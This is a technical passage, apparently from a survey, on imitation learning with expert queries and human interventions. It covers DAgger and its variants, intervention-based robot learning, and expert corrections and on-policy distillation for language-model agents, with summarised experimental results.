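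In the kart game, a human labelled about 1,000 steps, or one lap, per round. Extra laps of ordinary demonstrations did not reduce the cloned controller's falls. After 20 rounds, SMILe's controller still fell about twice per lap. DAgger's controller almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. It also steered more smoothly.

The expert in Super Mario Bros. was a planner, which labelled 5,000 steps in each of 20 rounds. Mario still got stuck against obstacles in early rounds, but the dataset then included those states, labelled with the planner's way out. When the learner took full control from the second round, Mario eventually covered an average distance of 2,980 on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long. Halving β, the planner's share of control, each round raised this to 3,030. Ross and colleagues suggest that a stuck learner produces thousands of near-identical states, and that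 a little help from the planner frees Mario to reach more varied ones. Too much help slowed learning, and when β shrank by only 10% per round, the policy was still improving after 20 rounds.

The handwriting test needed no expert, because the dataset of about 6,600 words already contained the correct letters. The program read each word from left to right and used its previous guess to help predict the next letter. It got 82% of letters right when it ignored the previous letter, and 83.6% after training with the correct previous letter as input. Training on its own guesses with DAgger raised this to 85.5%. The gain is modest, probably because one wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input.

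In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how much the choice of states matters. They trained a simulated arm to push objects aside until it could grasp a target. The expert, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, received every object's position, while the learner lost track of objects hidden behind the arm. With 26,373 labels from the expert's own runs, the learner succeeded in 66.7% of test scenes. With the same number of labels in states the learner had reached, it succeeded in 87.8%. More than four times as many labels from the expert's runs raised success to only 78.8%, while three rounds of DAgger with the same larger total raised it to 90.7%. Most of DAgger's improvement came in its first round.

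The learner that reached those states had already trained on expert labels, so the 87.8% measures how useful the states are but doesn't account for the labels used in finding them. The expert's extra information may also matter. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026), the experts were optimisation programs with different amounts of information. DAgger clearly helped with the expert that had full information, but helped only marginally with the others.

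### Using the labels in a penalty

An imitation penalty during reinforcement learning can also use DAgger's labels. Like a penalty toward a reference policy, it then applies in the learner's own states, but it uses the expert's actual labels instead of the reference policy's predictions of them.

After each batch of episodes, the training program would send some of the visited states to the expert and add the answers to a set of labels, L. It would then increase

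J(π) = E[ Σ r(s, a) ] − α · E_L[ −ln π(a_E | s) ],

where E_L averages over the labelled states. Without the reward term, this is DAgger with the logarithmic loss.

In the earlier verge example, with α = 0.455, a reference policy trained without recordings from the verge kept the learner's probability of steering left, the correct action, to 8%. Suppose the driver labels the learner's states on the verge, and a reference policy retrained on those labels gives steering left a probability of 99%. With the same reward and α, the learner then steers left 99.9% of the time, because the penalty and the reward now both favor steering left.

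L accumulates states from earlier learners, including some that the current learner no longer visits. The program could give newer labels more weight, but it might then forget old corrections. Labels also arrive only after the learner has acted. If a car takes its first icy bend far too fast, the driver can mark the right speed only once the car has taken the bend. The cautious imitator of Cohen and colleagues would ask the driver before taking it.

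Evidence for combining expert labels with rewards is mostly indirect. Boyalakuntla and colleagues minimised KL(expert‖learner), a forward KL penalty, in the learner's states, but their learner received no reward. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "RL with expert advice" for settings where a learner can both query an expert and observe rewards. The paper cites theoretical work on such settings, but its own experiments use only queries.

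### What a label is worth

Earlier results showed that, in the worst case, querying the expert takes as many episodes as cloning. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, argue for counting labelled states instead, because an expert doesn't have to label whole episodes. They define C as the cost of labelling one of the learner's states divided by the cost of recording one step of a demonstration. C is at least 1, and it is higher if labelling is more tedious than demonstrating.

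Their method, STAGGER, runs the current policy for an episode, picks one state from it at random, asks the expert for the action there, and updates the policy before the next episode. If the expert is deterministic and the policy class Π contains the expert's policy, then after n labels the loss is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

u·T·( ln|Π| + 2 ln(1/δ) ) / n.

The same money buys C·n recorded steps for cloning, or C·n/T demonstrations. Foster and colleagues' result shows that cloning's loss is then at most proportional to R·T·ln|Π|/(C·n), where R is the most an episode can earn. STAGGER therefore has the better guarantee when C is well below R/u. On a 600-step drive that earns 1 point per step, with a soft verge and a u of 20, STAGGER keeps this advantage until a label costs about 30 times as much as a recorded step. Beside the ditch, R/u is 1 and the advantage disappears.

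STAGGER needs fewer labels because the policy improves after each one. When an expert labels a whole episode, all the labels concern the same policy, and many may repeat a correction that the first one already made. But STAGGER needs a new episode for every label, and Li and Zhang count only the labels, not the episodes. That is reasonable in a simulator, but collecting a thousand labels for a real car would take a thousand drives.

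In tests on four simulated walking and running tasks, with 1,000-step episodes and trained networks as experts, STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels. On the two-legged walker task, it was still worth using when each label cost about three times as much as a label for cloning. The gains were smaller on the two easier tasks. All four tasks have continuous actions, which the theorem does not cover.

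WARM-STAGGER begins with demonstrations and then adds queries. Li and Zhang illustrate the benefit with a path along a cliff, where a wrong step means a fatal fall. Now and then the expert drifts onto a safe slope, where a wrong step leads to a rest area that the expert never enters. A cloned policy learns the path but gets trapped in the rest area because it has no example of how to leave. With STAGGER, the learner keeps falling off the cliff in early episodes, so it learns the path slowly. With WARM-STAGGER, it learns the path from the demonstrations and the way out of the rest area from a few queries. In a simulation with 200 states on the path and 1,000 on the slope, a learner that started from 800 recorded steps needed much less annotation than one using either source alone. With only 200 recorded steps, the learner still had to learn the path first.

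On the walking and running tasks, WARM-STAGGER did about as well as STAGGER when labels and recorded steps cost the same. When labels cost twice as much, it did somewhat better than both alternatives if a suitable share of the budget went to demonstrations. The researchers tried shares of an eighth, a quarter and a half, and a user would not know beforehand which to choose.

The expert can also label only the states likely to be informative. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a method that selects these states based on how unfamiliar they are.

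How much interaction helps also depends on how well the learner can represent the expert. In 100 simulated grid worlds, Laskey and colleagues found that DAgger beat cloning when the learner was a linear classifier, but not when it was a deep decision tree. Viano and colleagues found that both methods got worse when they shrank the learner's neural network. Their alternative, OVI, also queries the expert in the learner's states, but uses the answers to estimate which actions are valuable instead of copying every choice. It did well even with the smallest network. So a small learner may benefit from querying the expert, but copying the answers may not be the best way to use them.

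### Labelling without control

A planner can label thousands of states accurately without tiring, but people find this difficult. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, used DAgger to teach a small drone to avoid trees. The drone flew itself while a human pilot used a joystick to show the correct steering, which the program recorded but did not carry out. Because the drone did not respond to the joystick, the pilot tended to turn too hard, and the learner began to copy this. The pilot also reacted late when the drone did something unexpected.

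The researchers added a line to the camera image showing roughly where the pilot's command would take the drone. They also let the pilot label recorded flights played back at a third of normal speed. After three rounds, the drone flew about 50 metres between failures in a park and about 40 metres in a dense forest, where the pilot averaged about 80 metres. In the forest, the second round was slightly worse than the first. The researchers did not train a controller on an equal amount of extra demonstrations, so we can't tell from these flights whether the labels were worth the effort.

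Laskey and colleagues did make that comparison, with ten students who taught a robot arm to separate one object from a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. After another 40 demonstrations, the robot succeeded about 60% of the time. When the students instead labelled 40 of the robot's own attempts from half-speed video, it succeeded about 40% of the time. Five of the students later tried to reproduce their own controller movements in the labelling program. The correlation between their labels and the original movements was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending the arm, where 1 would be a perfect match.

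Poor labels may not explain the whole difference. DAgger ran for only two rounds, and the robot's mistakes put it in positions that required more complicated movements. In the simulated grid worlds with the decision tree, DAgger did as well as cloning even when 30% of the labels were random. Random errors average out over enough labels, but a consistent error such as turning too hard does not.

Many of the labels may also be useless. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, object that DAgger has the expert label states that neither the expert nor a good learner would ever visit. In the robot study, the robot spent much of its early attempts in parts of the workspace that did not matter once it had learned the task. Labels for these states take up the expert's time and, if the learner is too simple to fit every label, can make it perform worse in the states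 that do matter.

Early learners can also be dangerous. Sharing control with the expert through β reduces the risk, but it requires the expert's actions during the flight, so it doesn't work with labels from slowed-down video. The drone's pilot therefore took over or forced an emergency landing when a crash seemed likely, so the dataset lacked some of the states that DAgger was supposed to collect. According to Ross and colleagues, the guarantee still holds if the learner can learn a policy that stays within the region the pilot considers safe.

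## Learning from people who take over the controls

The drone's pilot took over only to prevent crashes, but several later methods use such interventions as their main source of training data. A person watches the learner act, takes control when something goes wrong, and then hands control back. This is less work than labelling every state, and the person gets normal feedback because the machine responds to every correction.

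### Human-gated DAgger

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, let the person decide who is in control. Their method, human-gated DAgger, works as follows:

1. Train a first policy by behaviour cloning.
2. Let the learner drive while the person watches.
3. The person takes the wheel on judging that the car has entered an unsafe state, and keeps it until the car is safe again.
4. Record the person's actions during the takeover, together with what the learner could observe. Record no labels while the learner drives.
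5. Add the new labels to all the earlier ones, retrain, and return to step 2.

If the car drifts onto the verge twice in a 600-step drive and the driver needs 20 steps each time to bring it back, the method adds 40 labels, whereas DAgger would add 600.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a two-lane road with a stationary car about every 30 metres. Every policy started from the same 10,000 labels and trained for five more rounds, each adding about 2,000 labels. In simulation, human-gated DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than DAgger or further cloning. DAgger became unstable in later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that its labels got worse because the car no longer responded reliably to the driver's steering. Their version of DAgger switched control at random between the driver and the policy, and the driver's share, β, was still 0.44 in the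 last round. The comparison is evidence against this random switching, but not against labelling recordings afterwards.

### What a takeover means

Human-gated DAgger assumes that the person's actions during a takeover are right and should be copied. A takeover can also mean that the learner's preceding actions were wrong, or that the learner should have avoided the whole situation. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A learner that copies the driver will brake hard at the last moment, when it should have slowed down much earlier.

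Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), by Spencer and colleagues, also uses the steps before the takeover. It learns a cost score Q(s, a) for each action and always picks the action with the lowest score. Training pushes the scores toward three conditions:

- Q(s, a) ≤ 0 for the learner's actions while the person was content to watch.
- Q(s, a) > 0 for the learner's last actions before a takeover.
- Q(s, a_E) < Q(s, a) during a takeover, where a_E is the person's action and a is any other.

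In experiments with a one-tenth-scale car, EIL counted the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad. If the person took over at step 50, EIL would treat the first 35 steps as good enough and the next 15 as mistakes, and would learn to copy what the person did from there. Human-gated DAgger would discard all 50 steps.

The table shows how many steps the car needed before it could reliably take a sharp right turn without a collision, and how jerky its steering was at the end of training.

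| Method | Steps under human control | All steps | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Not achieved after 1,680 | Not achieved after 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| Human-gated DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

Human-gated DAgger avoided collisions sooner but weaved from side to side, since most of its data came from abrupt recoveries. It is equivalent to EIL without the judgements about the learner's own actions, so comparing the two isolates what those judgements contribute. In simulation, EIL did better for the same amount of human control. Spencer and colleagues also prove that a policy can copy every recovery perfectly and still need constant intervention, because human-gated DAgger's training objective does not reward avoiding the situations that require it.

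RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) derives its reward from takeovers. The step just before a takeover receives a reward of −1, and every other step receives 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning then identifies which earlier actions made the takeover likely. The method needs no task reward, and the person's actions don't have to be good, as long as the person tends to step in when the learner is doing badly.

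Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated experts of varying skill. The tasks were turning a pen with a robot hand, walking on two legs and hopping on one. In the table, 100 is the score of a strong reference policy.

| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF, takeovers at costly mistakes | RLIF, random takeovers | Human-gated DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
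| Walking | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walking | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopping | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

RLIF could far outperform a poor expert, but the expert's timing was much better than its actions. In the column for serious mistakes, a separate value function determined when the expert should step in, and RLIF's results got worse when Luo and colleagues made that function less accurate. Human-gated DAgger used a cruder trigger: the expert took over when the learner's action differed greatly from its own. The table therefore compares both when the expert took over and how each method used the takeovers. Random takeovers isolate the effect of timing within RLIF, and they usually lowered the score. But they still gave 75 in the hopping task with the weakest expert, so timing doesn't explain all of RLIF's success.

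People also supplied real takeovers for a robot arm. It learned to fit a peg into a tight hole in 20 minutes, with a 100% success rate, and to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate.

### Adding corrections to reinforcement learning

When a task has its own reward, corrections can be treated simply as extra experience. HIL-SERL, the system described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), works this way. A classifier gives a reward when it detects from camera images that the task is complete. An operator watches the robot and can take over with a 3D mouse. Half of each training batch comes from a small store of human data and half from the robot's experience. If there are 3,000 human steps and 30,000 robot steps, each human step appears about ten times as often as each robot step. HIL-SERL has no imitation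 penalty, so the corrections affect the policy only through the critic's estimates of action values.

HIL-SERL learned to assemble a computer motherboard, fit a timing belt and whip a block out of a Jenga tower. It reached nearly perfect success on most tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. On average, its success rate was about twice that of imitation learning with the same amount of human data, and the robot worked 1.8 times as fast. This comparison measures the contribution of reinforcement learning, not of the corrections. Luo, Xu and colleagues also ran ablations and concluded that the corrections were crucial, especially for tasks that are hard to learn from scratch.

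A penalty lets the corrections act on the policy directly:

J(π) = E[ Σ r(s, a) ] − α · E_H[ ‖π(s) − a_H‖² ],

where E_H averages over the steps that the human controlled, π(s) is the learner's action and a_H is the human's. This is a penalty on recorded actions, but the recordings come from places where the learner got into difficulty. Parnichkun, Dailey and Yamashita (2022), in *ReIL*, used such a penalty to train a mobile robot to navigate indoors. They also copied the learner's own recorded actions, with a tenth of the weight, to steady the training.

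Parnichkun and colleagues warn that combining reward with takeovers can teach a learner to provoke them. Suppose the learner earns 0.2 points per step and the human earns 1. If a mistake makes the human take over for 20 steps, the mistake appears to lead to 20 points instead of 4. ReIL prevents this by treating the takeover as the end of the episode when calculating value, and by giving it a lower value than any possible future without a takeover. With a reward of at least 1 per step and γ = 0.99, acting forever is worth at least 100, so the takeover must be worth less than 100. Parnichkun and colleagues report that their robot learned quickly from occasional corrections and avoided the later decline they observed with human-gated DAgger.

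### Loosening the penalty where people are inconsistent

A fixed penalty weight treats every correction as equally reliable. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (December 2025) found that operators picked up a decorative knot in much the same way each time but varied widely when hanging it on a small hook. Their method, SiLRI, therefore sets the strength of imitation separately for each state.

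SiLRI fits a reference policy to the demonstrations and corrections. In each state, the reference policy predicts a mean action μ_H(s) and a spread σ_H(s), and training aims to satisfy

‖π(s) − μ_H(s)‖² ≤ 6σ_H(s) + 0.1.

The action has six components, each ranging from −1 to 1. The robot can depart from the mean by 0.19 in every component at once if the spread is 0.02, and by 0.47 if the spread is 0.2.

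A network supplies a penalty weight λ(s) for each state. The weight rises where the robot is over its limit and falls where it is under. The policy then minimises

[ −Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) · ‖π(s) − μ_H(s)‖² ] / (1 + λ(s)).

At λ = 1, reward and imitation each have a weight of one half. In a cabinet-opening task, the average λ rose above 1 early in training and later settled near 0.3, which gives reward a weight of about 0.77 and imitation about 0.23.

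Zhao and colleagues tested SiLRI on eight tasks with two types of robot arm. They started each task with 20 demonstrations and trained for 40 to 65 minutes. SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. The table shows success rates after training on two of the tasks. Each rate is based on 15 attempts. In the disturbed versions, the researchers moved the object while the robot was reaching for it.

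| Method | Close bin | Close bin, disturbed | Hang knot | Hang knot, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-gated DAgger | 93% | 7% | 53% | 27% |
| HIL-SERL | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| SiLRI | 100% | 93% | 100% | 53% |

SiLRI did no better than human-gated DAgger in an undisturbed spoon-lifting task, where both succeeded 87% of the time. All three methods were also tested in a larger workspace than HIL-SERL's original one, which made exploration harder for HIL-SERL.

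In an ablation on the bin task, the robot became just as successful without the penalty but took about 13 minutes longer to get there. Keeping the penalty's weight constant at 0.5 gave as fast a start as the original penalty, but success declined as more poor corrections came in. All of these runs kept the corrections in the critic's training data.

### A separate limit for each joint

A correction may be precise in one direction and careless in another. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, September 2026) extends the idea to individual parts of an action. It starts with a vision-language-action model, the same kind of robot model as OpenVLA. This model stays frozen and proposes an action, and a small policy learns to adjust the proposal.

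A separate network predicts how a person would correct each proposal. For every component i of the action, it gives a corrected value c_i and a spread σ_i. Training then tries to keep

ρ = average over i of (a_i − c_i)² / σ_i²

below 0.3, where a_i is what the robot does. A departure of 0.1 adds 1 to the sum before averaging if the spread is 0.1, but only 0.11 if the spread is 0.3. On a phone-charging task, the spread of real corrections differed by about a factor of three between the joints of the arm, so the same departure could count nine times as much in one joint as in another.

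The table compares BEE with the frozen model alone and with RLT, another method that trains a small policy on top of a frozen model and uses corrections. Human control is the share of training steps that the operator took over.

| Task | Frozen model, success | RLT, success | RLT, human control | BEE, success | BEE, human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in a phone charger | 90% | 58% | 22.5% | 100% | 12.2% |
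| Hang up a snack packet | 0% | 22% | 62.1% | 85% | 17.0% |
| Align a cloth | 37% | 73% | 85.3% | 90% | 65.3% |
| Place a bowl (simulated) | 28% | 77% | 26.2% | 90% | 27.4% |

Each real task used 90 episodes on the robot, 20 of them collected in advance as human corrections. For the charger and the cloth, the success rate covers only the final, precise part of the task. RLT reached 97% on the charger with about three times as much online data, so BEE's advantage there is mainly that it learns faster. On the cloth task, the operator still had to control the robot for almost two thirds of training.

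DAgger reduced the success rate on the charger task from the frozen model's 90% to 63%, which suggests that copying the operator's corrections can damage a good policy. SiLRI and HIL-SERL never succeeded on the snack or bowl tasks, even though the operator was in control more than 90% of the time. They had to learn the policy from scratch, whereas BEE started with a capable model, so their failures provide little evidence about their constraints.

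The ablations are a fairer test. When the researchers replaced BEE's separate limits with a single limit per state, its success rate stayed the same on the charger task but was much lower on the snack packet task. Copying raw corrections instead of modelling them also did much worse on the snack packet. These tests isolate the effect of how BEE uses corrections, but don't measure what it could achieve without any.

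### Learning from corrections between rounds

Other systems collect a batch of attempts and corrections and then retrain the whole model. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used this approach in *π\*0.6* (2025). Its method, RECAP, trains a value function and uses it to mark each action as better or worse than expected. The robot model receives this mark as an extra input, so it can learn from both kinds of action and later be set to produce the better kind. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP for humanoid robots in shops. This version marks every human correction as good, whatever the value function estimates. This prevents errors in the value function from causing useful recoveries to be marked as bad, but it also means the operator's mistakes are marked as good. Because RECAP learns from corrections and the robot's own attempts together, an improvement in the final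 policy is not enough to determine which of them caused it.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation*, judge each action by whether it brought the task closer to completion. Their method, GR-BC, was published in October 2026 and needs no reward model or critic. It has four steps:

1. Take a state from every half second of every recording, including failed attempts and takeovers, and link each state to the next.
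2. Also link states from different recordings if they look alike from all three cameras and the gripper is in the same position.
3. Find the shortest path from each state to a successful finish. Its length estimates how many steps remain.
4. Clone the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that reduced the number of remaining steps.

In one assembly task, 255 remaining steps counted as zero progress. A sequence of 30 actions has a weight of 1.49 if it saves 30 steps, 1.19 if it saves five, and zero if it saves none. The robot can therefore ignore some actions in a successful recording and copy some from a failed one.

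After a few rounds, GR-BC reached 91% success on precise tasks such as inserting a memory stick and tightening screws. The table gives success rates for inserting a graphics card with one of the three robot models tested, with about 120 new attempts per round.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for all actions | 0% | 8% | 17% | 63% |
| GR-BC | 0% | 14% | 67% | 92% |

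Li and colleagues call the comparison method DAgger-style, but it copies both the human's actions and the robot's own, including the robot's mistakes. That makes it weaker than human-gated DAgger, which copies only the human's actions. Their ablation removes parts of the graph, and all the main methods learn from attempts with takeovers, so the experiments isolate the effect of the weighting but not of the corrections.

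### The limits of human supervision

People need time to notice a problem, and at ten decisions a second, a one-second delay means ten more bad steps before the takeover. Human-gated DAgger learns nothing from those steps, and Kelly and colleagues consider it unsuitable where the person can't recognise danger and react quickly. EIL marks a fixed number of steps before each takeover as bad, which works if the number roughly matches the delay. RLIF can penalise steps further back, because with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a penalty of −1 still counts as −0.90 ten steps earlier.

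Taking over too often also slows learning. In EIL's driving simulation, a moderate threshold for stepping in worked best. An expert who stepped in early kept the learner from reaching varied states, while one who rarely stepped in taught it very little. Zhao, Jin and colleagues gave their operators a written procedure. The operator completes the first three to five episodes, then lets the robot fail when it goes badly wrong. If the robot goes wrong twice in the same place, the operator steps in earlier next time. After five failures in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task again.

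Operators differ in skill and consistency. When pushing a T-shaped block, a skilled operator needed 99 steps on average and an unskilled one 125. In the last ten minutes of an hour's training, SiLRI's success rate stayed around 74% across the two operators. Human-gated DAgger averaged 63% at the end, but its range went as low as 40%. There was only one run per operator, so the difference could partly be chance. Spencer and colleagues found a similar problem in a racing game where the expert was a neural network that often judged similar states very differently. EIL and human-gated DAgger learned fastest at first, but both levelled off early.

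SiLRI and BEE give inconsistent corrections less influence, and GR-BC gives no weight to actions that made no progress. But consistency is only a rough guide to quality. An operator who always turns too hard is consistent, so SiLRI and BEE would make the robot follow that mistake most closely. People also rely on memory, as Zeng and colleagues stress, so two different corrections in what looks like the same state may both be right.

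Long sessions are also difficult because a person has less to do as the learner improves but must still be ready for a rare failure. RLIF, SiLRI and HIL-SERL trained for between 20 minutes and 2.5 hours per task, so they provide little evidence about how well people stay attentive over a full working day.

Some methods let the robot decide when it needs help. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) requests help when a state is unfamiliar or risky, within a budget for human interventions. Kelly and colleagues' system, which trains an ensemble of networks, could support a similar rule. It records how much the networks disagree whenever the driver takes over, and averages the values from the last quarter of takeovers to set a warning threshold. Kelly and colleagues suggest that, after training, the system could hand control to a more cautious program when disagreement exceeds this threshold. Spencer and colleagues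 object that sudden requests are harder for people to handle than takeovers they initiate themselves, and that frequent switching can make the machine unstable. The networks may also agree on a wrong action, in which case the robot wouldn't ask for help.

A robot arm can miss a bin harmlessly, but some states, such as a car driving into traffic, are too dangerous to let a learner reach. Kelly and colleagues trained a policy on a real car with a safety driver on board and the other cars simulated. If a supervisor always steps in two seconds before a collision, the training data contain nothing from those two seconds, so the learner must avoid getting that close to a collision once the supervisor is gone. Penalizing takeovers encourages this without requiring a crash. Spencer and colleagues prove that a learner can, in principle, find a nearly optimal policy for staying out of bad states from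 emergency stops alone, without any recorded recoveries.

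## Expert corrections for language-model agents

A language-model agent works on a task over many turns. On each turn it writes some reasoning and a command, a program runs the command, and the model receives the output. Fixing a software bug can take 80 turns of searching, editing and testing. The state is the entire history, so the agent's wrong guesses and failed commands become part of the input for its next action.

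Expert transcripts contain few histories with earlier mistakes in them. If an expert opens the right file on turn 3, its transcript doesn't show what to do on turn 20 after reading six wrong ones. In nearly all the research on this problem, the expert is a stronger model rather than a person.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured the drift on ten software problems. They compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with two smaller models trained on its transcripts. A separate model converted each history into a list of 4,096 numbers, and the researchers measured how far apart the learners' and the expert's lists were on each turn. The distance dipped until about turn 10, then rose sharply until turn 30 and steadily after that. Random groups of Claude's own attempts stayed close together, so ordinary variation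 doesn't explain the growth. However, a different history isn't necessarily worse, since a learner may find another good route to the fix.

### An expert that takes over partway

Lauffer and colleagues' remedy, on-policy expert corrections, has six steps:

1. Pick a turn between 0 and 30 at random.
2. Let the learner work on the task until that turn.
3. Give the expert model the history, rewritten in its usual format, and let it finish the task. Nothing in the input indicates that another model wrote the beginning.
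4. Keep the attempt only if the finished code passes all the task's tests.
5. Discard attempts with the same command three times in a row, or with 20 or more file-reading commands in a row.
6. Fine-tune the learner to predict the expert's turns. The learner's own turns stay in the input but don't count toward the loss.

In one attempt, the learner spent 29 turns failing to find a bug. The expert then found it, wrote a fix and tested it.

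DAgger has the expert label every state the learner reaches. Here, only the expert's first action follows a history the learner wrote alone, since its later actions follow a history both models wrote. The advantage is that tests can check a finished attempt, which they can't do for a single label.

The learners were the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, both already trained on Claude transcripts. The expert was Claude for the larger learner and an open 32-billion-parameter model for the smaller one. The table gives the larger learner's results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

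| Further training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 2,000 expert-only transcripts | 34.4% |
| 3,000 expert-only transcripts | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 expert-only transcripts | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 expert-only transcripts | 40.0% |

Training on the mixtures gave scores 4 to 5 percentage points higher than training on about the same number of expert-only transcripts. Each figure has a sampling error of about 2 points, so the lead is promising but not certain. Training on the learner's own successful attempts made the larger learner much worse and barely changed the smaller one. Corrections raised the smaller learner's score on another test set, SWE-bench Lite, from 13.3% to 17%.

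The loss and the filtering both mattered. When the loss also counted the larger learner's own turns, its score fell to 31.8%, losing almost all of its gain. Without the filter for repetition, the larger learner scored 36.4% and the smaller one 11%, below its starting point. The repetitive attempts had all passed the tests, so a correct final answer doesn't guarantee that an attempt is a good training example.

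It is less clear that the corrections taught recovery. When GPT-5 classified the larger learner's attempts that ended without a submission, it attributed 58% of them to loops. The share was 50% after training on 3,000 expert-only transcripts and 54% after training on the best mixture. Later takeovers seemed to help more than early ones, but only by eight issues out of 500.

Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks DAgger's no-regret guarantee. The parts of each transcript that the learner wrote also become outdated as training changes the learner, though collecting more rounds of data could fix this. They tested the method only on software tasks.

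### Repairing the learner's worst drafts

*LLM4Cov* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to checking hardware designs. Its agent writes a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to a simulated chip, and revises it using the simulator's feedback. The score is coverage, or how much of the design the testbench exercises.

The learner had 4 billion parameters and the expert 30 billion. Training had three stages. The first used only the expert's work. In the second, the learner wrote several drafts, the expert repaired mainly the worst ones, and the simulator selected the repair that raised coverage most. In the third, the learner repaired its own drafts under the same selection rule. The share of testbenches that reached the required coverage on 83 designs was:

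| Model | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Learner before training | 28.4% |
| After the expert's work | 60.2% |
| After the expert's repairs | 67.0% |
| After its own repairs | 69.2% |
| Expert | 63.9% |

Most of the gain came from the first stage. But in a separate comparison with the same number of simulator runs, the learner improved more from the expert's repairs of the learner's drafts than from the expert's repairs of its own drafts. The learner probably overtook the expert because it trained on the best of several repairs instead of the expert's typical work. The gain from the last stage was equivalent to fewer than two designs, so it is weak evidence that self-repair helps.

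Zhang, Yu and colleagues also shortened the agent's input history to the design, the latest testbench and its feedback, so older mistakes can't accumulate. This raised the expert's own pass rate from 59.5% to 63.9%. This approach suits tasks in which the latest file contains everything useful from earlier attempts, which isn't true of a long search through unfamiliar code.

### On-policy distillation

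In on-policy distillation, the learner writes the whole text and the expert only scores it. Papers on the method call the two models the student and the teacher. For each token a that the learner writes in state s, the program looks up the probability that the expert would have given it and computes

ln π(a | s) − ln π_E(a | s).

Averaged over the learner's choices, this is KL(learner‖expert), so training maximises

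J(π) = −E[ Σ KL( π(·|s_t) ‖ π_E(·|s_t) ) ].

On-policy distillation trains a model with only a penalty for diverging from a reference policy, measured in the learner's own states, without a task reward. When language models train on human feedback, the same penalty usually keeps a model near its supervised starting point. In distillation, the reference policy is a model worth imitating, and the best possible result is an exact copy of it. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes switching to this method as a "one-line change" to programs that already use a KL penalty.

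Most programs use the token-level form of this penalty, which leaves later disagreements out of each token's penalty. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* that an upper bound on the variance of these updates grows with the square of the text's length. If each token's penalty also includes later disagreements, the bound grows with the fourth power of the length.

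The main attraction of on-policy distillation is that it takes less computation than the alternatives. Thinking Machines cites results from the Qwen3 team, whose starting model scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. In its own experiment, Thinking Machines raised a model's score from 60% to 70% and estimated that training on more expert-written answers would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation. These figures exclude the computation used to train the expert, which may itself have needed a long run of reinforcement learning.

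Developers now use this method to train large models. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten specialist experts, each of which scored the learner's own text.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) compares on-policy distillation with expert corrections on software tasks. Its main method randomly chooses whether the learner or the expert acts on each turn. The expert supplies a label either way, and acts less often as training proceeds. In a second version, the learner acts first and the expert finishes, as in Lauffer and colleagues' method. The expert was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. The table shows the share of 466 SWE-bench Verified issues resolved.

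| Training | 4-billion-parameter learner | 8-billion-parameter learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Expert-only transcripts | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Learner first, then expert | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Control drawn on every turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Randomly choosing whether the learner or the expert acts helped most early in training, when a weak learner working alone often reached a dead end. The expert can be a closed model, because it only has to supply an action. On-policy distillation needs the expert's token probabilities, which, as Li, Qiang and colleagues note, closed models such as GPT don't provide.

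### When the expert is unreliable on the learner's text

On-policy distillation assumes that a token is good if the expert gives it a high probability. Thinking Machines calls the penalty "unhackable" because a low divergence always means behaviour that is probable under the expert. But in its example, the expert's scores penalised the phrases that led the learner into error and left the wrong final answer unpenalised, since that answer was predictable from the text before it. Fu and colleagues found a worse case, in which the learner repeated text in a loop. The expert also gave the repeated tokens high probabilities, so the penalty did little to discourage the loop.

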